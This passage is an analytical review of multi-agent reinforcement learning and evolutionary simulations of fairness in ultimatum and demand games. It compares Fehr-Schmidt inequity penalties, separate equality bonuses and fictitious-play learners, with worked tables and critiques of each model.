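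### One learner against a fixed responder

In the two-player ultimatum game, de Jong and colleagues let the proposer learn for 10,000 rounds, starting from an equal split of 100 units. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, with α set to 0.6.

| Proposer's β | Can the responder refuse? | Predicted split | Average split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50/50 | 50.1/49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100/0 | 100/0 |
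| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7/27.3 | 72.3/27.7 |

The proposer found all three solutions without either repair, and it reached the same splits from other acceptable starting points. With a β of 0.7, above the switch point of 0.5, it gave away half whether or not the responder could refuse. With a β of 0.3, it left the responder with nothing unless the responder could refuse.

The responder does not learn in any of these simulations. It refuses whenever its utility falls below 0. A selfish proposer would also do best to keep 72.7 units against this responder, so the predicted split in the last row differs from 100/0 entirely because of the responder's fixed α, and not because of the penalties in the learner's own reward. The result shows that the automaton can find the largest demand a fixed opponent will accept, even when its reward drops sharply just above that demand. This is useful to know, but it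 is closer to optimisation than to bargaining.

The last row also varies much more than the others, with a standard deviation of 5.5 units compared with 0.2 or less. A split is accepted only if each side keeps at least 27.3 units, and accepted splits that average 72.3 can have a standard deviation of at most about 4.6. The average therefore seems to include some demands that the responder refused. Both agents received nothing in those cases, so their material payoffs were probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

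### Two learners in the demand game

Both agents learn in the demand game. Under the standard learning rule, their claims averaged 46.5 and 46.6 units, but none of the 1,000 runs maintained an acceptable split for the full 10,000 rounds. With the two repairs, every run did, and each agent claimed 48.2 units on average, leaving 3.6 units unclaimed. Leaving some units unclaimed makes sense for agents that keep exploring, because claiming slightly too little loses an agent a unit or two, while claiming slightly too much can leave both with nothing.

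The agents never used their option to cancel a deal after seeing the result, and removing the option did not change their claims. The acceptance threshold, which allows splits as unequal as 27.3/72.7, therefore cannot have led them to an equal split. The equal starting point does not explain the result either, since other acceptable starting points made no significant difference.

The penalties may also have brought the agents' claims closer together by another route. If the other claim stays the same, an agent that is behind gains 1.6 in shaped reward for each unit it adds to its claim, while an agent that is ahead gains only 0.7. The agent that is behind should therefore tend to raise its claim faster until the two claims together approach 100. But selfish Q-learners can also settle on equal splits most of the time, and de Jong and colleagues did not run the same automata with both weights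 at 0, so it is unclear how much of the equality comes from the penalties. Combining payoff and penalties in one number makes it harder still to tell which of them drove the learning. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping payoff and fairness in separate tables.

### Games with 3 to 100 agents

In the ultimatum game with more than two agents, every agent except the last learns. The last agent gets what the others leave and again follows the fixed rule. These games also needed the repairs.

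| Agents | Smallest share the last agent accepts | Typical learner receives | Last agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 41 | 18 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 29 | 13 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With three agents, the first two learn to take equal shares, and the last gets less than half as much as either of them. The first agent could have kept 68.4 units and left 15.8 for each of the others, and neither would have refused. De Jong and colleagues explain that the first two agents raise their demands at the same time until the last agent is close to refusing. After that, neither can take more unless the other takes less.

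Many unequal splits between the two learners would be just as stable as the equal one, so the starting point matters a little. When de Jong and colleagues started from 1,000 random acceptable splits instead of the equal split, the first agent received 42 units on average instead of 41, and the standard deviation rose from 1.6 to 4. An agent that began with more than the other tended to keep its advantage.

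De Jong and Tuyls later repeated the three-agent game for 2,000 rounds. In the run they show, the last agent refused five times, so the three agents together lost only 500 of the 200,000 units available.

With 100 agents, the order reverses and the last agent receives the most, because the 99 learners each aim to demand about 1 unit but can only do so approximately, and the last agent gets whatever they leave unclaimed. At the original settings, the agents maintained an acceptable split in only 81% of runs. In the demand game with 100 agents, they did so in 45% of runs with the option to cancel and 25% without it. De Jong and colleagues then lowered the learning rate and the minimum spread by a factor of ten, and every run succeeded.

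In the demand game with 3, 4 or 10 agents, claims were close to equal. The option to cancel made the agents more cautious. Four agents with this option claimed a total of 98 of the 100 units, and every run maintained a solution. Without the option, they claimed all 100, but 7% of runs failed to maintain a solution.

### Whether the agents learn human fairness

In the ultimatum game in De Jong and colleagues' *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, the programmer gives the responder a willingness to refuse poor offers, so the responder does not have to learn it. This willingness is the most important part of human fairness in the game, because it protects the responder. A responder that learned from the shaped reward would have good reason to refuse 20 units, since accepting them would be worth −16. But it might need many rounds to learn this, and the proposer would be learning at the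 same time. The simulations do not test whether such a responder would end up with 27 units.

The agents also need to start from a split that all of them accept. If any agent refuses the initial split, automata without the repairs stay stuck there. Automata with the repairs instead all learn to demand nothing, probably because the second repair lowers every claim, including that of the agent that refused because its share was too small. De Jong and colleagues therefore used only equal or other acceptable splits as starting points. If two agents with these weights drew their first claims at random between 0 and 100 in the demand game, both would accept the result only about 23% of the time. Two companies that built their agents separately could not rely on starting from an acceptable split.

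All agents in a game share one α and one β. De Jong and colleagues expect very similar results with individual weights, and say that shared weights mainly make it easier to calculate the solution the agents should find. Expecting similar results is reasonable in the two-player ultimatum game, because only the proposer's β and the responder's α affect the split. It is less obviously reasonable in the demand game, where both agents learn and a more envious agent would raise its claim faster.

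The simulations were judged against calculated solutions, which differ from what people do. In these solutions the proposer offers about 28 units, while people offer about 40 on average. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the match with people is "more qualitative than quantitative", and say that there are no human data for their ultimatum game with more than two players.

Their own survey shows how hard it would be to choose weights that match people in general. They asked students and university staff how they would divide imaginary sums of money, and received 160 usable answers. The average offer was 45% of €10 but only about 25% of €100,000. The Fehr-Schmidt formula with fixed weights predicts the same percentage for any sum. A responder with an α of 0.6 would accept the average offer for €10 and refuse the one for €100,000.

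In the same survey, some people offered a poorer partner more than half. De Jong and colleagues suggest dividing each agent's payoff by a priority before comparing payoffs. If two agents have priorities of 1 and 4, a 20/80 split then counts as equal. The same automata could use this reward, but de Jong and colleagues reported no simulations with it.

De Jong and Tuyls made a more modest claim in 2010, that an agent bargaining with people can earn the most if someone first estimates those people's α and β, and that it will then be "just fair enough". This describes the proposer in the simulations well, but a selfish agent with the same estimates would make the same offer as long as the proposer's own β is below 0.5.

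### Fixed agents in place of the penalties

In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), the learners' reward is their own material payoff, without the Fehr-Schmidt penalties. Agents play ultimatum games in pairs with their neighbours in a network where a few agents have many links and most have few. In place of the penalties, the population can include agents with a fixed strategy that always offer 45 units out of a sum rescaled to 100 and refuse anything less.

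Each learner has one automaton and uses the same number as its offer and as its acceptance threshold. Half of the learners start near 0 and half near 45. In some simulations, an agent can also break its link with a neighbour that offers less than the agent itself would accept, and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours instead. The larger the difference, the more likely this is. After 3,000 games per agent, populations of 200 had reached the following averages, which include the fixed agents:

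| Share of fixed agents | Average offer, fixed links | Successful deals, fixed links | Average offer, changeable links | Successful deals, changeable links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 63% | 0.1 | 62% |
| 30% | 26.4 | 57% | 44.5 | 87% |
| 50% | 41.7 | 70% | 44.7 | 91% |
| 80% | 44.7 | 88% | 44.9 | 97% |

Without fixed agents, offers fall almost to zero. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of the learning method, because two automata that adapt to each other tend to drive each other's strategies down. But one would also expect this of selfish learners with no memory and no regard for later rounds. Lowering the shared number lets a learner keep more as proposer, and as responder it loses nothing by accepting more offers.

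When links are fixed, a 30% share of fixed agents is not enough to make the learners offer 45 units. The average offer of 26.4 implies that the learners offer only about 18. A learner is in the same position as a selfish proposer that cannot tell which responders are envious. If the other learners accept almost anything, offering 45 earns more than offering almost nothing only when fixed agents make up more than 45% of the learner's neighbours.

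When links can change, a much smaller minority of fixed agents is enough. In populations of 100, only 10% of the agents had to be fixed to bring the average offer close to 45. One agent in these networks ended up linked to 70 others. If that agent is fixed, most learners bargain with it regularly, however rare fixed agents are in the population.

The fixed agents influence the learners mainly through the offers they refuse. In a small test with two learners, de Jong and colleagues included a fixed agent that offered 45 units but accepted 10. Both learners ended up offering and accepting 10, even when they had started by offering 45. A designer who wants selfish learners to make fair offers therefore needs agents that refuse unfair ones, because generous examples are not enough.

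This approach shows how much refusals reduce payoffs when they fail to change the other side's behaviour. It does not show what inequity aversion in a learner's reward can achieve, because no learner has it. Agents take both roles equally often on average, so a successful deal is worth an average of 50 units to each agent, whatever the split. In populations of 200 with fixed links, adding 30% of fixed agents raises offers but lowers the average payoff per game from about 31 units to 29, because more deals fail. With changeable links, the same share of fixed agents raises the average payoff from 31 units to about 43.

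## Simulations in which equal splits earn a separate reward

In simulations published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reward fairness separately instead of subtracting penalties from the payoff. Their agents play the ultimatum game in fixed roles, with the same three offers and thresholds as the selfish Q-learners described earlier (30, 50 or 80 units out of 100). In addition to its payoff, each agent earns a bonus *r* in every round where both receive the same amount.

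### Two tables and one decision

Each agent keeps two Q-tables, one that estimates its long-run payoff and one that estimates its long-run bonus. To choose an action, the agent combines the two estimates:

combined value = (1 − ω) × payoff estimate + ω × bonus estimate.

The fairness weight ω ranges from 0, where the agent considers only its payoff, to 1, where it ignores its payoff. (One sentence in the paper has ω = 1 for the payoff-only case, but the formula makes it ω = 0.) Except when it explores, the agent takes the action with the highest combined value. It then updates both tables by the usual rule, with the same settings as before (η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9).

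Suppose *r* is 20 units, the proposer has just offered 50, and the responder would have accepted 30. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 20 in every round gives a bonus estimate of 200 for another equal offer. For a low offer it is 180, because the proposer misses one bonus. Let the payoff estimates be 640 for the low offer and 630 for the equal one. The low offer earns 20 more units immediately, but its payoff estimate is only 10 higher because low offers have sometimes led to refusals later.

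| ω | Combined value of offering 30 | Combined value of offering 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 640 + 0.2 × 180 = 548 | 0.8 × 630 + 0.2 × 200 = 544 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 640 + 0.5 × 180 = 410 | 0.5 × 630 + 0.5 × 200 = 415 | 50 |

With these estimates, the proposer switches to the equal offer when ω exceeds one third. In the simulations, proposers in this state tend to make the low offer only when ω is below about 0.3.

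Dividing the combined value by 1 − ω leaves the payoff estimate plus ω/(1 − ω) times the bonus estimate. To the agent, an equal outcome is therefore worth an extra

b = ωr/(1 − ω)

units of payoff. With *r* at 20, *b* is 5 units when ω is 0.2, 20 units when ω is 0.5 and 80 units when ω is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues expect *r* and ω to have qualitatively the same effect, and this formula shows why. Apart from the random starting values in the tables, two agents with the same *b* should behave alike.

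The two tables are not quite equivalent to a single table trained on payoff plus bonus. Suppose a proposer with an ω of 0.5 offers 50 and returns to the same state. It updates its payoff estimate using the best payoff available next, which is 640 for a low offer, and its bonus estimate using the best bonus, which is 200 for an equal offer. Together these values are worth 420, but the proposer can make only one of the two offers, and neither offer is worth more than 415.

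*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that dividing a reward this way overestimates the value of states in which the tables give different actions the highest value. In one example, an agent with two equally valuable goals and a γ above 0.5 stays where it is forever, because waiting seems to keep both goals within reach. A proposer has no such waiting move. If all its offers lead to equally good states, the overestimate is the same for each and doesn't affect the choice. But the distortion could matter when an offer changes what the responder does next. Laroche and colleagues suggest updating every table using the action the agent would actually take next.

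### More equal offers, but a lower threshold

Zhang and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each combination of *r* and ω. As *r* or ω increases, the share of equal offers rises from about 85%, which Zheng and colleagues found for selfish agents, to nearly 100%.

Selfish responders already average a material payoff of about 47 units at that rate, so making every deal equal moves only about 3 units from the proposer to the responder, and the total stays at 100.

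As ω rises from 0, a responder threshold of 50 at first becomes more common. Responders then switch abruptly to 30 and return to 50 at higher values of ω. As ω approaches 1, all three thresholds become about equally common. The pattern is similar for bonuses of 10, 30 and 50 units, but the changes begin at a lower ω when the bonus is larger.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues set *r* to 20 units and followed 500 runs at each of three fairness weights:

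| ω | Value of equality, *b* | Offers | Thresholds | Average material payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | Mostly 50, some 30 | Mostly 50, some 30 | Responder gets less |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | More often 30 than 50 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | Mostly 50, some 30 | Equal |

### Why responders lower their threshold and raise it again

When ω is 0.2, the bonus is worth only 5 units to the proposer, so a proposer that sees a threshold of 30 tends to lower its offer. The responder therefore needs the threshold of 50 to protect itself, and its combined estimates favour that threshold in the two most common states, where both agents last chose 30 or both last chose 50.

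When ω is 0.5, the proposer offers 50 even to a responder that would accept 30. The separate tables show that in some states, including the one that follows an equal deal with a threshold of 50, the proposer's payoff estimate is higher for the low offer, but the estimated bonus for an equal split outweighs the difference. An offer of 50 combined with a threshold of 30 can last here, although it soon breaks down between selfish agents.

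The threshold now matters mainly when the proposer explores. The proposer chooses at random in one round out of a hundred, which produces an offer of 30 about once in 300 rounds. A responder with a threshold of 30 accepts this offer and gets 30 units. A responder with a threshold of 50 refuses it, and both agents get zero. Because these payoffs are equal, the refusal earns the bonus, which is worth 20 units when ω is 0.5. This is less than the 30 units from accepting, so the responder comes to estimate a higher value for the lower threshold.

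When ω is 0.8, the same bonus is worth 80 units, so refusing is better and the threshold of 50 returns. The change should come where the bonus is worth exactly as much as the low offer:

ωr/(1 − ω) = 30.

For an *r* of 20 units, this gives an ω of 0.6, between the two cases. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation and say only that the responder can no longer accept a low offer, even an accidental one. But the calculation also fits their simulations with ω fixed and *r* rising. At an ω of 0.2, the threshold of 50 should return only when *r* exceeds 120 units, more than the whole sum, and it did not return within the range they tried. At an ω of 0.8, it should return once *r* passes 7.5 units, and they found that the stage with low thresholds narrows when ω is high.

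Zhang and colleagues describe responders in the middle stage as "forgiving" and say the pattern fits daily experience. This reads a lot into a preference about a rare accident. At an ω of 0.5, the advantage of accepting is 10 units of payoff once in 300 rounds, or a thirtieth of a unit per round on average. The advantage is so small that this is probably why neither threshold disappears. In both stages, about 99% of rounds end in an equal deal.

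Agents also take a long time to learn such a small advantage. Each run lasts 100 million rounds, or more than three years at one negotiation per second. The proposer makes an accidental low offer roughly 330,000 times in a run, but only about three times in the first 1,000 rounds. Agents that had negotiated a few thousand times could behave quite differently from the settled agents in these results.

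The paper does not test the pattern on people, who would meet far fewer accidental offers. In their review of the field, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning still lacks enough direct experimental validation as an account of human behaviour, and add that other models of learning may reproduce the same patterns.

### When only the responder values fairness

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues made the proposer selfish and left the responder with both tables. They cite experiments in which responders are more sensitive to fairness than proposers. The proposer in this version observes only its own last offer.

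Both agents settle on 30 when *r* and ω are low, and on 50 when these parameters are high enough. The fairness term can therefore move play from wholly unfair to wholly fair, even though only one agent has it. The responder's material payoff rises by 20 units, from 30 to 50, compared with a gain of about 3 in the first version.

Giving the bonus only to the responder is a cleaner test of a fairness term than giving it to both agents. The proposer's reward is then always its own payoff, so it gains from raising its offer only if the responder refuses low ones. When both agents earn the bonus, the proposer may offer equal splits solely because of its own bonus, and at an ω of 0.5 it keeps offering them even though most responders would accept less.

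The responder's bonus has the same effect here as envy. Once *b* exceeds 30 units, the responder does better by refusing an offer of 30 than accepting it, even if the proposer never changes. The proposer then learns that low offers fail. This should happen at an ω of about 0.6 when *r* is 20 units, and about 0.38 when *r* is 50 units.

This boundary changes little if the responder looks ahead. By the earlier calculation, this proposer gives up a well-established low offer only after 34 refusals in a row. The prospect of equal deals that far off lowers the bonus the responder needs from 30 units to about 28.6.

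The responder should have no forgiving stage in this version, because a selfish proposer that learns an offer of 30 will be accepted will offer 30. The threshold of 80 also remains rare, even when the responder ignores its payoff, probably because a selfish proposer facing this threshold would learn to offer 80 and keep 20, which earns no bonus.

Zhang and colleagues changed both the proposer's reward and the information it sees between the two versions, so the versions are not directly comparable. Within the second version, the proposer's information stays the same as ω and *r* change, so the rise from 30 to 50 is still good evidence that the responder's bonus matters. But they did not pair a selfish proposer that sees the responder's threshold with a responder that earns the bonus. Selfish responders already do well against such proposers, so the bonus would add less.

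The jump to a fully equal split also depends on the proposer having only three possible offers. If it could offer any whole number of units, a responder with a *b* of 35 would refuse 34 and accept 35, so a selfish proposer would offer 35. It would offer half only when *b* reached about 50, which requires an ω of 0.71 if *r* is 20 units.

### Failed deals that count as fair

Because two zero payoffs earn the bonus, an agent with a very high ω gains little more from an equal deal than from a failed one. With an *r* of 20 units and an ω of 0.99, the combined value for that round is 20.3 for an equal deal and 19.8 for a failed deal. When ω is 1, both are worth 20.

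If both agents have an ω of 1, the proposer still offers 50, because this earns the bonus whatever the responder's threshold is. But the responder's threshold is 80 in about a third of rounds, and the deal then fails, so each agent receives an average of about 33 units per round instead of 50.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Someone who values only equality would prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where people's welfare differs. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies this objection to fairness rules in machine learning. It argues that machine learning researchers have adopted equality alone as their standard by default, and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

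An obvious repair is to make the fairness reward depend on how much the agents receive together. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this for agents that share a common resource, such as a machine that only one of them can use at a time. Each agent's reward is

(ū/c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|),

where *u* is the agent's own average payoff so far, *ū* is the average across all agents, *c* is the largest payoff possible in one step and ε is a small positive number. The numerator rewards using the resource fully. The denominator reduces the reward of any agent that is above or below the average.

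For a single division of 100 units, with *c* at 100 and ε at 0.1, this reward is 5 for an equal split and 1 for a 70/30 split. A failed deal earns nothing because the average is zero. But a 99/1 split still earns both the proposer and the responder about 0.46. The responder therefore earns more by accepting 1 unit than by refusing, so it cannot credibly threaten to refuse. This problem does not affect Jiang and Lu's own use of the formula, because agents that share a machine over time do not depend on a veto.

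In the ultimatum game, the bonus for two zero payoffs does harm when ω is near 1, but it also gives the responder its bargaining power at lower values. If Zhang and colleagues had given the bonus only for successful deals, the responder facing a selfish proposer would have lost the full 30 units with each refusal. To make 34 refusals worthwhile, the later bonuses would have had to be worth more than 1,000 units each, ten times the sum that the agents were dividing. A designer who wants a responder to refuse poor offers would do better to keep the bonus for failed deals and avoid extreme values of ω.

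### A fixed bonus compared with a graded penalty

Fehr and Schmidt's penalties grow with the gap between payoffs, whereas the bonus for an equal split disappears if there is any gap. Jiang and Lu used Fehr and Schmidt's formula for one of the groups they compared with their own agents, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes it as a way to improve cooperation.

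The table compares a bonus worth 30 units with a penalty that has an envy weight α of 0.75 and a guilt weight β of 0.3. Both make the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of 30 units.

| Outcome (proposer/responder) | Shaped rewards with the bonus | Shaped rewards with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 80, 80 | 50, 50 |
| 51/49 | 51, 49 | 50.4, 47.5 |
| 70/30 | 70, 30 | 58, 0 |
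| 80/20 | 80, 20 | 62, −25 |
| No deal | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

If the proposer offers 49 instead of 50, the responder's shaped reward falls by 31 with the bonus and by 2.5 with the penalty. Only an exactly equal split earns the bonus. A learner that raises its offer from 30 to 40 therefore gives up 10 units and gets nothing in return, so it can find the bonus only by chance. Chance is enough when there are three offers and one of them is an equal split, but an automaton that chooses from a continuous range would almost never offer exactly 50. A penalty with a β above 0.5, by contrast, raises the proposer's shaped reward with every step towards equality.

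The bonus also combines envy and guilt, which the penalty separates. A bonus worth 30 units makes the responder refuse offers below 30, but it also makes the proposer prefer an equal split to keeping 79 units. With the penalty, a designer can make an agent strongly averse to being behind without making it generous when it is ahead, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues vary the bonus between the two roles in their second version, but an agent that plays both roles with one ω cannot have envy without guilt.

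A large bonus can make a responder turn down offers that favour it. If *b* is 60, the responder refuses an offer of 55, because refusing earns the bonus of 60 and accepting earns only 55. The penalty can have this effect only when β is above 1. The problem is worse when an equal split is impossible. If two agents have to divide 101 units into whole numbers, only a failed deal can make their payoffs equal. An agent with a *b* above 50 would refuse 50 of the 101 units, although the other side would get only one unit more. A designer could avoid this by paying the bonus whenever the gap is small enough, or by letting the bonus shrink gradually as the gap grows, which would make it more like a penalty.

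Some evidence suggests that people treat exact equality as special. Güth, Huck and Müller (2001), in *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, replaced the equal split in a small ultimatum game with one that slightly favoured either the proposer or the responder. Proposers then made fair offers less often, which a penalty proportional to the gap would not readily explain. But *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* attempted to replicate this result online, and its data did not support the idea that an equal split is a focal point. The data fitted better with a concern for who is ahead, in which people expect proposers to act selfishly when a more generous split would reverse the two players' initial positions. Neither a bonus for exact equality nor a penalty based only on final payoffs considers those initial positions.

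## Simulations of fair-minded agents paired with selfish ones

A fair-minded agent could lose money when it bargains with agents that care only about their own payoff, because it turns down deals that a selfish agent would take. It could also gain, if its partners learn to ask for less. In the demand game that Torsell simulated, the fair-minded agent earns more than its selfish partner. In other models, whether it earns more depends on what the partner knows about it.

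### Learning from the partner's claims

Torsell's players divide 10 units in every round and can claim 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of them. Each pair stays together for 50 rounds. A player is either selfish or fair-minded and doesn't know which type its partner is.

The players learn by fictitious play. Each one uses its partner's past claims to predict the next claim, then makes the best reply. A player starts with a random weight between 0 and 1 for each of the three claims and adds 0.02 to a claim's weight whenever the partner makes that claim. The predicted probability that the partner will make a given claim next is that claim's weight divided by the total.

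Suppose a selfish player starts with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on its partner claiming 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the player claims 2.5, it gets 2.5 for certain. If it claims 5, it gets that amount unless the partner claims 7.5, so it expects 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If it claims 7.5, it gets that amount only when the partner claims 2.5, so it expects 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. It therefore claims 5. If the partner keeps claiming 7.5, the player switches to 2.5 after 21 rounds. A fair-minded player with the same starting weights, and with an envy weight α and a guilt weight β both equal to 0.25, would need 63 rounds to switch, and the game ends before then.

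Reinforcement learners have to learn the payoff of each action from the rewards they receive. Players in fictitious play know the payoffs and learn only how the partner behaves. One observation can therefore change the expected value of several claims at once, including claims the player did not make. Pairs usually settle within a few rounds, whereas Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners took tens of thousands of rounds. Players in fictitious play also never explore and have no discount factor. They maximise the expected reward of the current round, so they never hold out to change the partner's behaviour.

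### What each pair earns

Torsell ran 100,000 simulations for each kind of pair. In the results below, fair-minded players weight envy and guilt at 0.25 each. Payoffs are material, and a player who got an equal split in all 50 rounds would earn 250.

| Pair | Runs that end in an equal split | Rounds before the pair settles | Material payoff over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 82% | 6.1 | 228 each |
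| One of each | 90% | 4.9 | Selfish 223, fair-minded 236 |
| Two fair-minded players | 95% | 2.8 | 234 each |

The fair-minded player does better in mixed pairs because it rarely settles for the low claim. Suppose a player expects its partner to claim either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player claims 2.5 if it estimates the chance of 7.5 at more than 50%, while a fair-minded player does so only above 71%. Fair-minded players are also less willing to claim 7.5 themselves, but this difference is smaller. If the partner will claim either 2.5 or 5, a selfish player claims 7.5 when it estimates the chance of 2.5 at more than 67%, and a fair-minded player does so above 73%.

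When a mixed pair ends in an unequal split, the fair-minded player usually has the larger share (7.2% of all runs, compared with 2.1% for the selfish player). An unequal split puts one player ahead by 5 units per round, or 250 over the whole game, so the difference of 5.1 percentage points would give the fair-minded player an average lead of up to 12.75 units. This could explain almost all of its 13-unit lead.

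Two fair-minded players earn more than two selfish ones because they agree sooner. For a fair-minded player, claiming 5 of the 10 units is best under most beliefs about what the other player will claim, so both often claim 5 from the start. Selfish players react more strongly to their beliefs, and in more of the early rounds their claims either total more than 10, which earns them nothing, or less than 10, which leaves some units unclaimed.

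Equal splits become more common as the weight on fairness rises. When both players are fair-minded, 98.4% of runs end in an equal split at a weight of 0.5, 99.6% at 0.75 and all of them at 1. The exceptions come from the learning rule. At a weight of 0.5, a player claims 7.5 if it thinks its opponent is more than four times as likely to claim 2.5 as 5. With random starting weights in the learning rule, one player in eight begins with such a belief, so one pair in 64 consists of two such players. Each then sees only claims of 7.5, which don't change its estimate of how likely 2.5 is relative to 5. Both therefore keep claiming 7.5 and get nothing for all 50 rounds. This happens to 1.6% of pairs, which matches the simulations. At a weight of 0.75, the required ratio is eight, and one pair in 256 gets stuck.

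Stronger aversion to inequality also helps the selfish partner. At a weight of 1, every mixed pair ends in an equal split, and the selfish player earns 235, compared with 240 for the fair-minded one. A selfish player paired with another selfish player would earn only 228.

Torsell uses a single weight for both directions of inequality, so the simulations do not separate envy from guilt, but the probabilities above do. Only envy affects when a player settles for 2.5, because the player is never ahead in the outcomes it compares for that decision. When the player's partner may claim 2.5 or 5, only guilt affects when the player claims 7.5. The advantage over a selfish partner therefore comes from envy, and guilt reduces it. Guilt may still help two fair-minded players agree quickly, because it makes both less likely to start by claiming 7.5.

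The benefit of inequity aversion also depends on which unequal claims are available. If players can claim 4, 5 or 6, each player earns 222 in a selfish or mixed pair and 223 in a fair-minded pair. If they can claim 1, 5 or 9, two selfish players earn 179 each, the players in a mixed pair earn 192 and 194, and two fair-minded players earn 205 each.

### How the fair-minded type spreads

Torsell uses these payoffs in an indirect evolutionary model of the kind Güth and Yaari introduced, in which preferences guide play but spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Each player plays a 50-round game with one random partner. Each type then grows or shrinks according to its average payoff. With a selfish partner, a fair-minded player earns 236 and a selfish player earns 228. With a fair-minded partner, they earn 234 and 223. The fair-minded type therefore earns more whatever the mix of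 partners, so it eventually takes over a very large population, however rare it is at first. This holds for any process in which a type with a higher payoff grows faster. If growth is proportional to payoff, the fair-minded type would go from 1% to 99% of the population in a little over 200 generations.

In a small population, chance can eliminate a rare type before it spreads. Torsell simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players with random starting mixes. The fair-minded type took over in 990 of them. In the other ten, it had started with 20 players or fewer.

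Torsell draws no conclusion about how common inequity aversion should be among people, since the model contains only two types of player and one game. A preference that raises a player's payoff in this game may lower it in others.

### When players know each other's type

In Güth and Yaari's model of the ultimatum game, the fair-minded type spreads because proposers can see which responders would refuse a low offer, and they offer them more. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, studied players who know each other's preferences and play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If envy and guilt can evolve separately, envy grows until ultimatum offers approach half, and guilt declines until it no longer affects what players do. A player with strong guilt gives money away as dictator and gains nothing in return. Selection therefore produces the same combination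 of strong envy and no guilt that a designer who only wants money would choose.

If agents apply the same weight on inequality in both the ultimatum and dictator games, the outcome depends on the mix of games and on how their aversion grows with inequality. In one of Güth and Napel's versions, each further unit of inequality bothers the proposer more than the last. Players then split about 59/41 in the ultimatum game and give nothing as dictators, provided ultimatum games make up no more than about 80% of their encounters. Above that share, offers rise in both games. In the other version, each further unit bothers the proposer less than the last, and players split 75/25 in the ultimatum game and give nothing as dictators, whatever the mix.

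*Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007) lets players care about the other side's intentions as well. Players facing the same two games evolve a preference for returning kind and unkind treatment, but little concern for equality itself.

### When players do not know each other's type

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, compare known and hidden player types in the same game. Two players bid for parts of a sum that is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100 units. The second player sees the first player's bid before making its own, and neither learns the size of the sum until both have bid. If the two bids together don't exceed the sum, each player gets what it bid. Otherwise both get nothing. Fair players lose utility in proportion to the square of the difference between the bids.

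If both players are selfish, the first bids 50 and the second bids 25. The sum being divided is large enough to cover both bids only a quarter of the time, so the players earn an average of 12.5 and 6.25 units. A selfish second bidder bids less when the first bid is higher, which encourages the first player to bid high. A fair second bidder with the highest fairness weight in the study bids more instead, so a selfish first bidder who knows this bids only 30. The fair player then bids 32.5, the sum covers both bids 37.5% of the time, and the fair player earns an average of 12.2 units.

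Since the players are equally likely to bid first or second, the average payoffs at this weight are as follows:

| Pair, with types known | Average material payoff |
|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 9.4 each |
| One of each | Selfish 10.7, fair 11.9 |
| Two fair players | 11.5 each |

As in Torsell's model, a fair player earns more than a selfish player would, whether its partner is fair or selfish, so the fair type replaces the selfish type.

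The result changes if players know only how common each type is. If nearly everyone is selfish, the first player expects a selfish partner and bids 50. A fair partner then bids 37.5, and the sum is large enough to cover both bids only one time in eight. The fair partner earns 4.7 units on average, compared with 6.25 for a selfish player who bids 25 in the same position. A fair player also earns slightly less than a selfish one when bidding first, so it averages about 8.1 units over both positions, compared with 9.4 for a selfish player.

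The fair player still bids more in response to a high first bid, but this no longer makes the first player lower its bid. Kim and Lee find that only selfish players survive for most combinations of fairness weight and starting mix. Both types survive when the weight is high and most players start out fair. Kim and Lee attribute this to even slight uncertainty, although players in this version know nothing about a particular partner beyond the population shares.

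They also simulated 100 players in a circle who bargain with players up to ten places away but know the types of only their immediate neighbours. Each player can copy the type that earns more nearby. With a low fairness weight, both types persist. With a high weight, the fair type takes over if it starts out common; otherwise the selfish type mostly prevails. Knowing the types of only some partners can therefore be enough to keep fair players in the population.

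### Small groups

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, found that a willingness to refuse small offers can spread even when players cannot see each other's type, if they interact in small groups. In their ultimatum game, the proposer offers either half the sum or a very small amount. Selfish responders accept both offers, while vengeful ones refuse the small offer. Both types try to earn as much as they can as proposers, so neither feels guilt.

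Suppose ten players bargain over 100 units, each playing once as proposer and once as responder with each of the other nine. The small offer is 5 units, and selfish players are common enough that everyone makes it. As responder, a selfish player accepts all nine offers and collects 45 units, while a vengeful player rejects them and gets nothing. As proposer, a vengeful player earns 95 units more than a selfish one, because it cannot meet itself and so faces one fewer vengeful responder. Overall, the vengeful player finishes 50 units ahead.

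With 30 players, the selfish player would collect 145 units as responder and be 50 units ahead. In general, vengeful players have the advantage when the small offer is less than the total divided by the number of players. For an offer of 5 units out of 100, they have the advantage in groups of fewer than 20.

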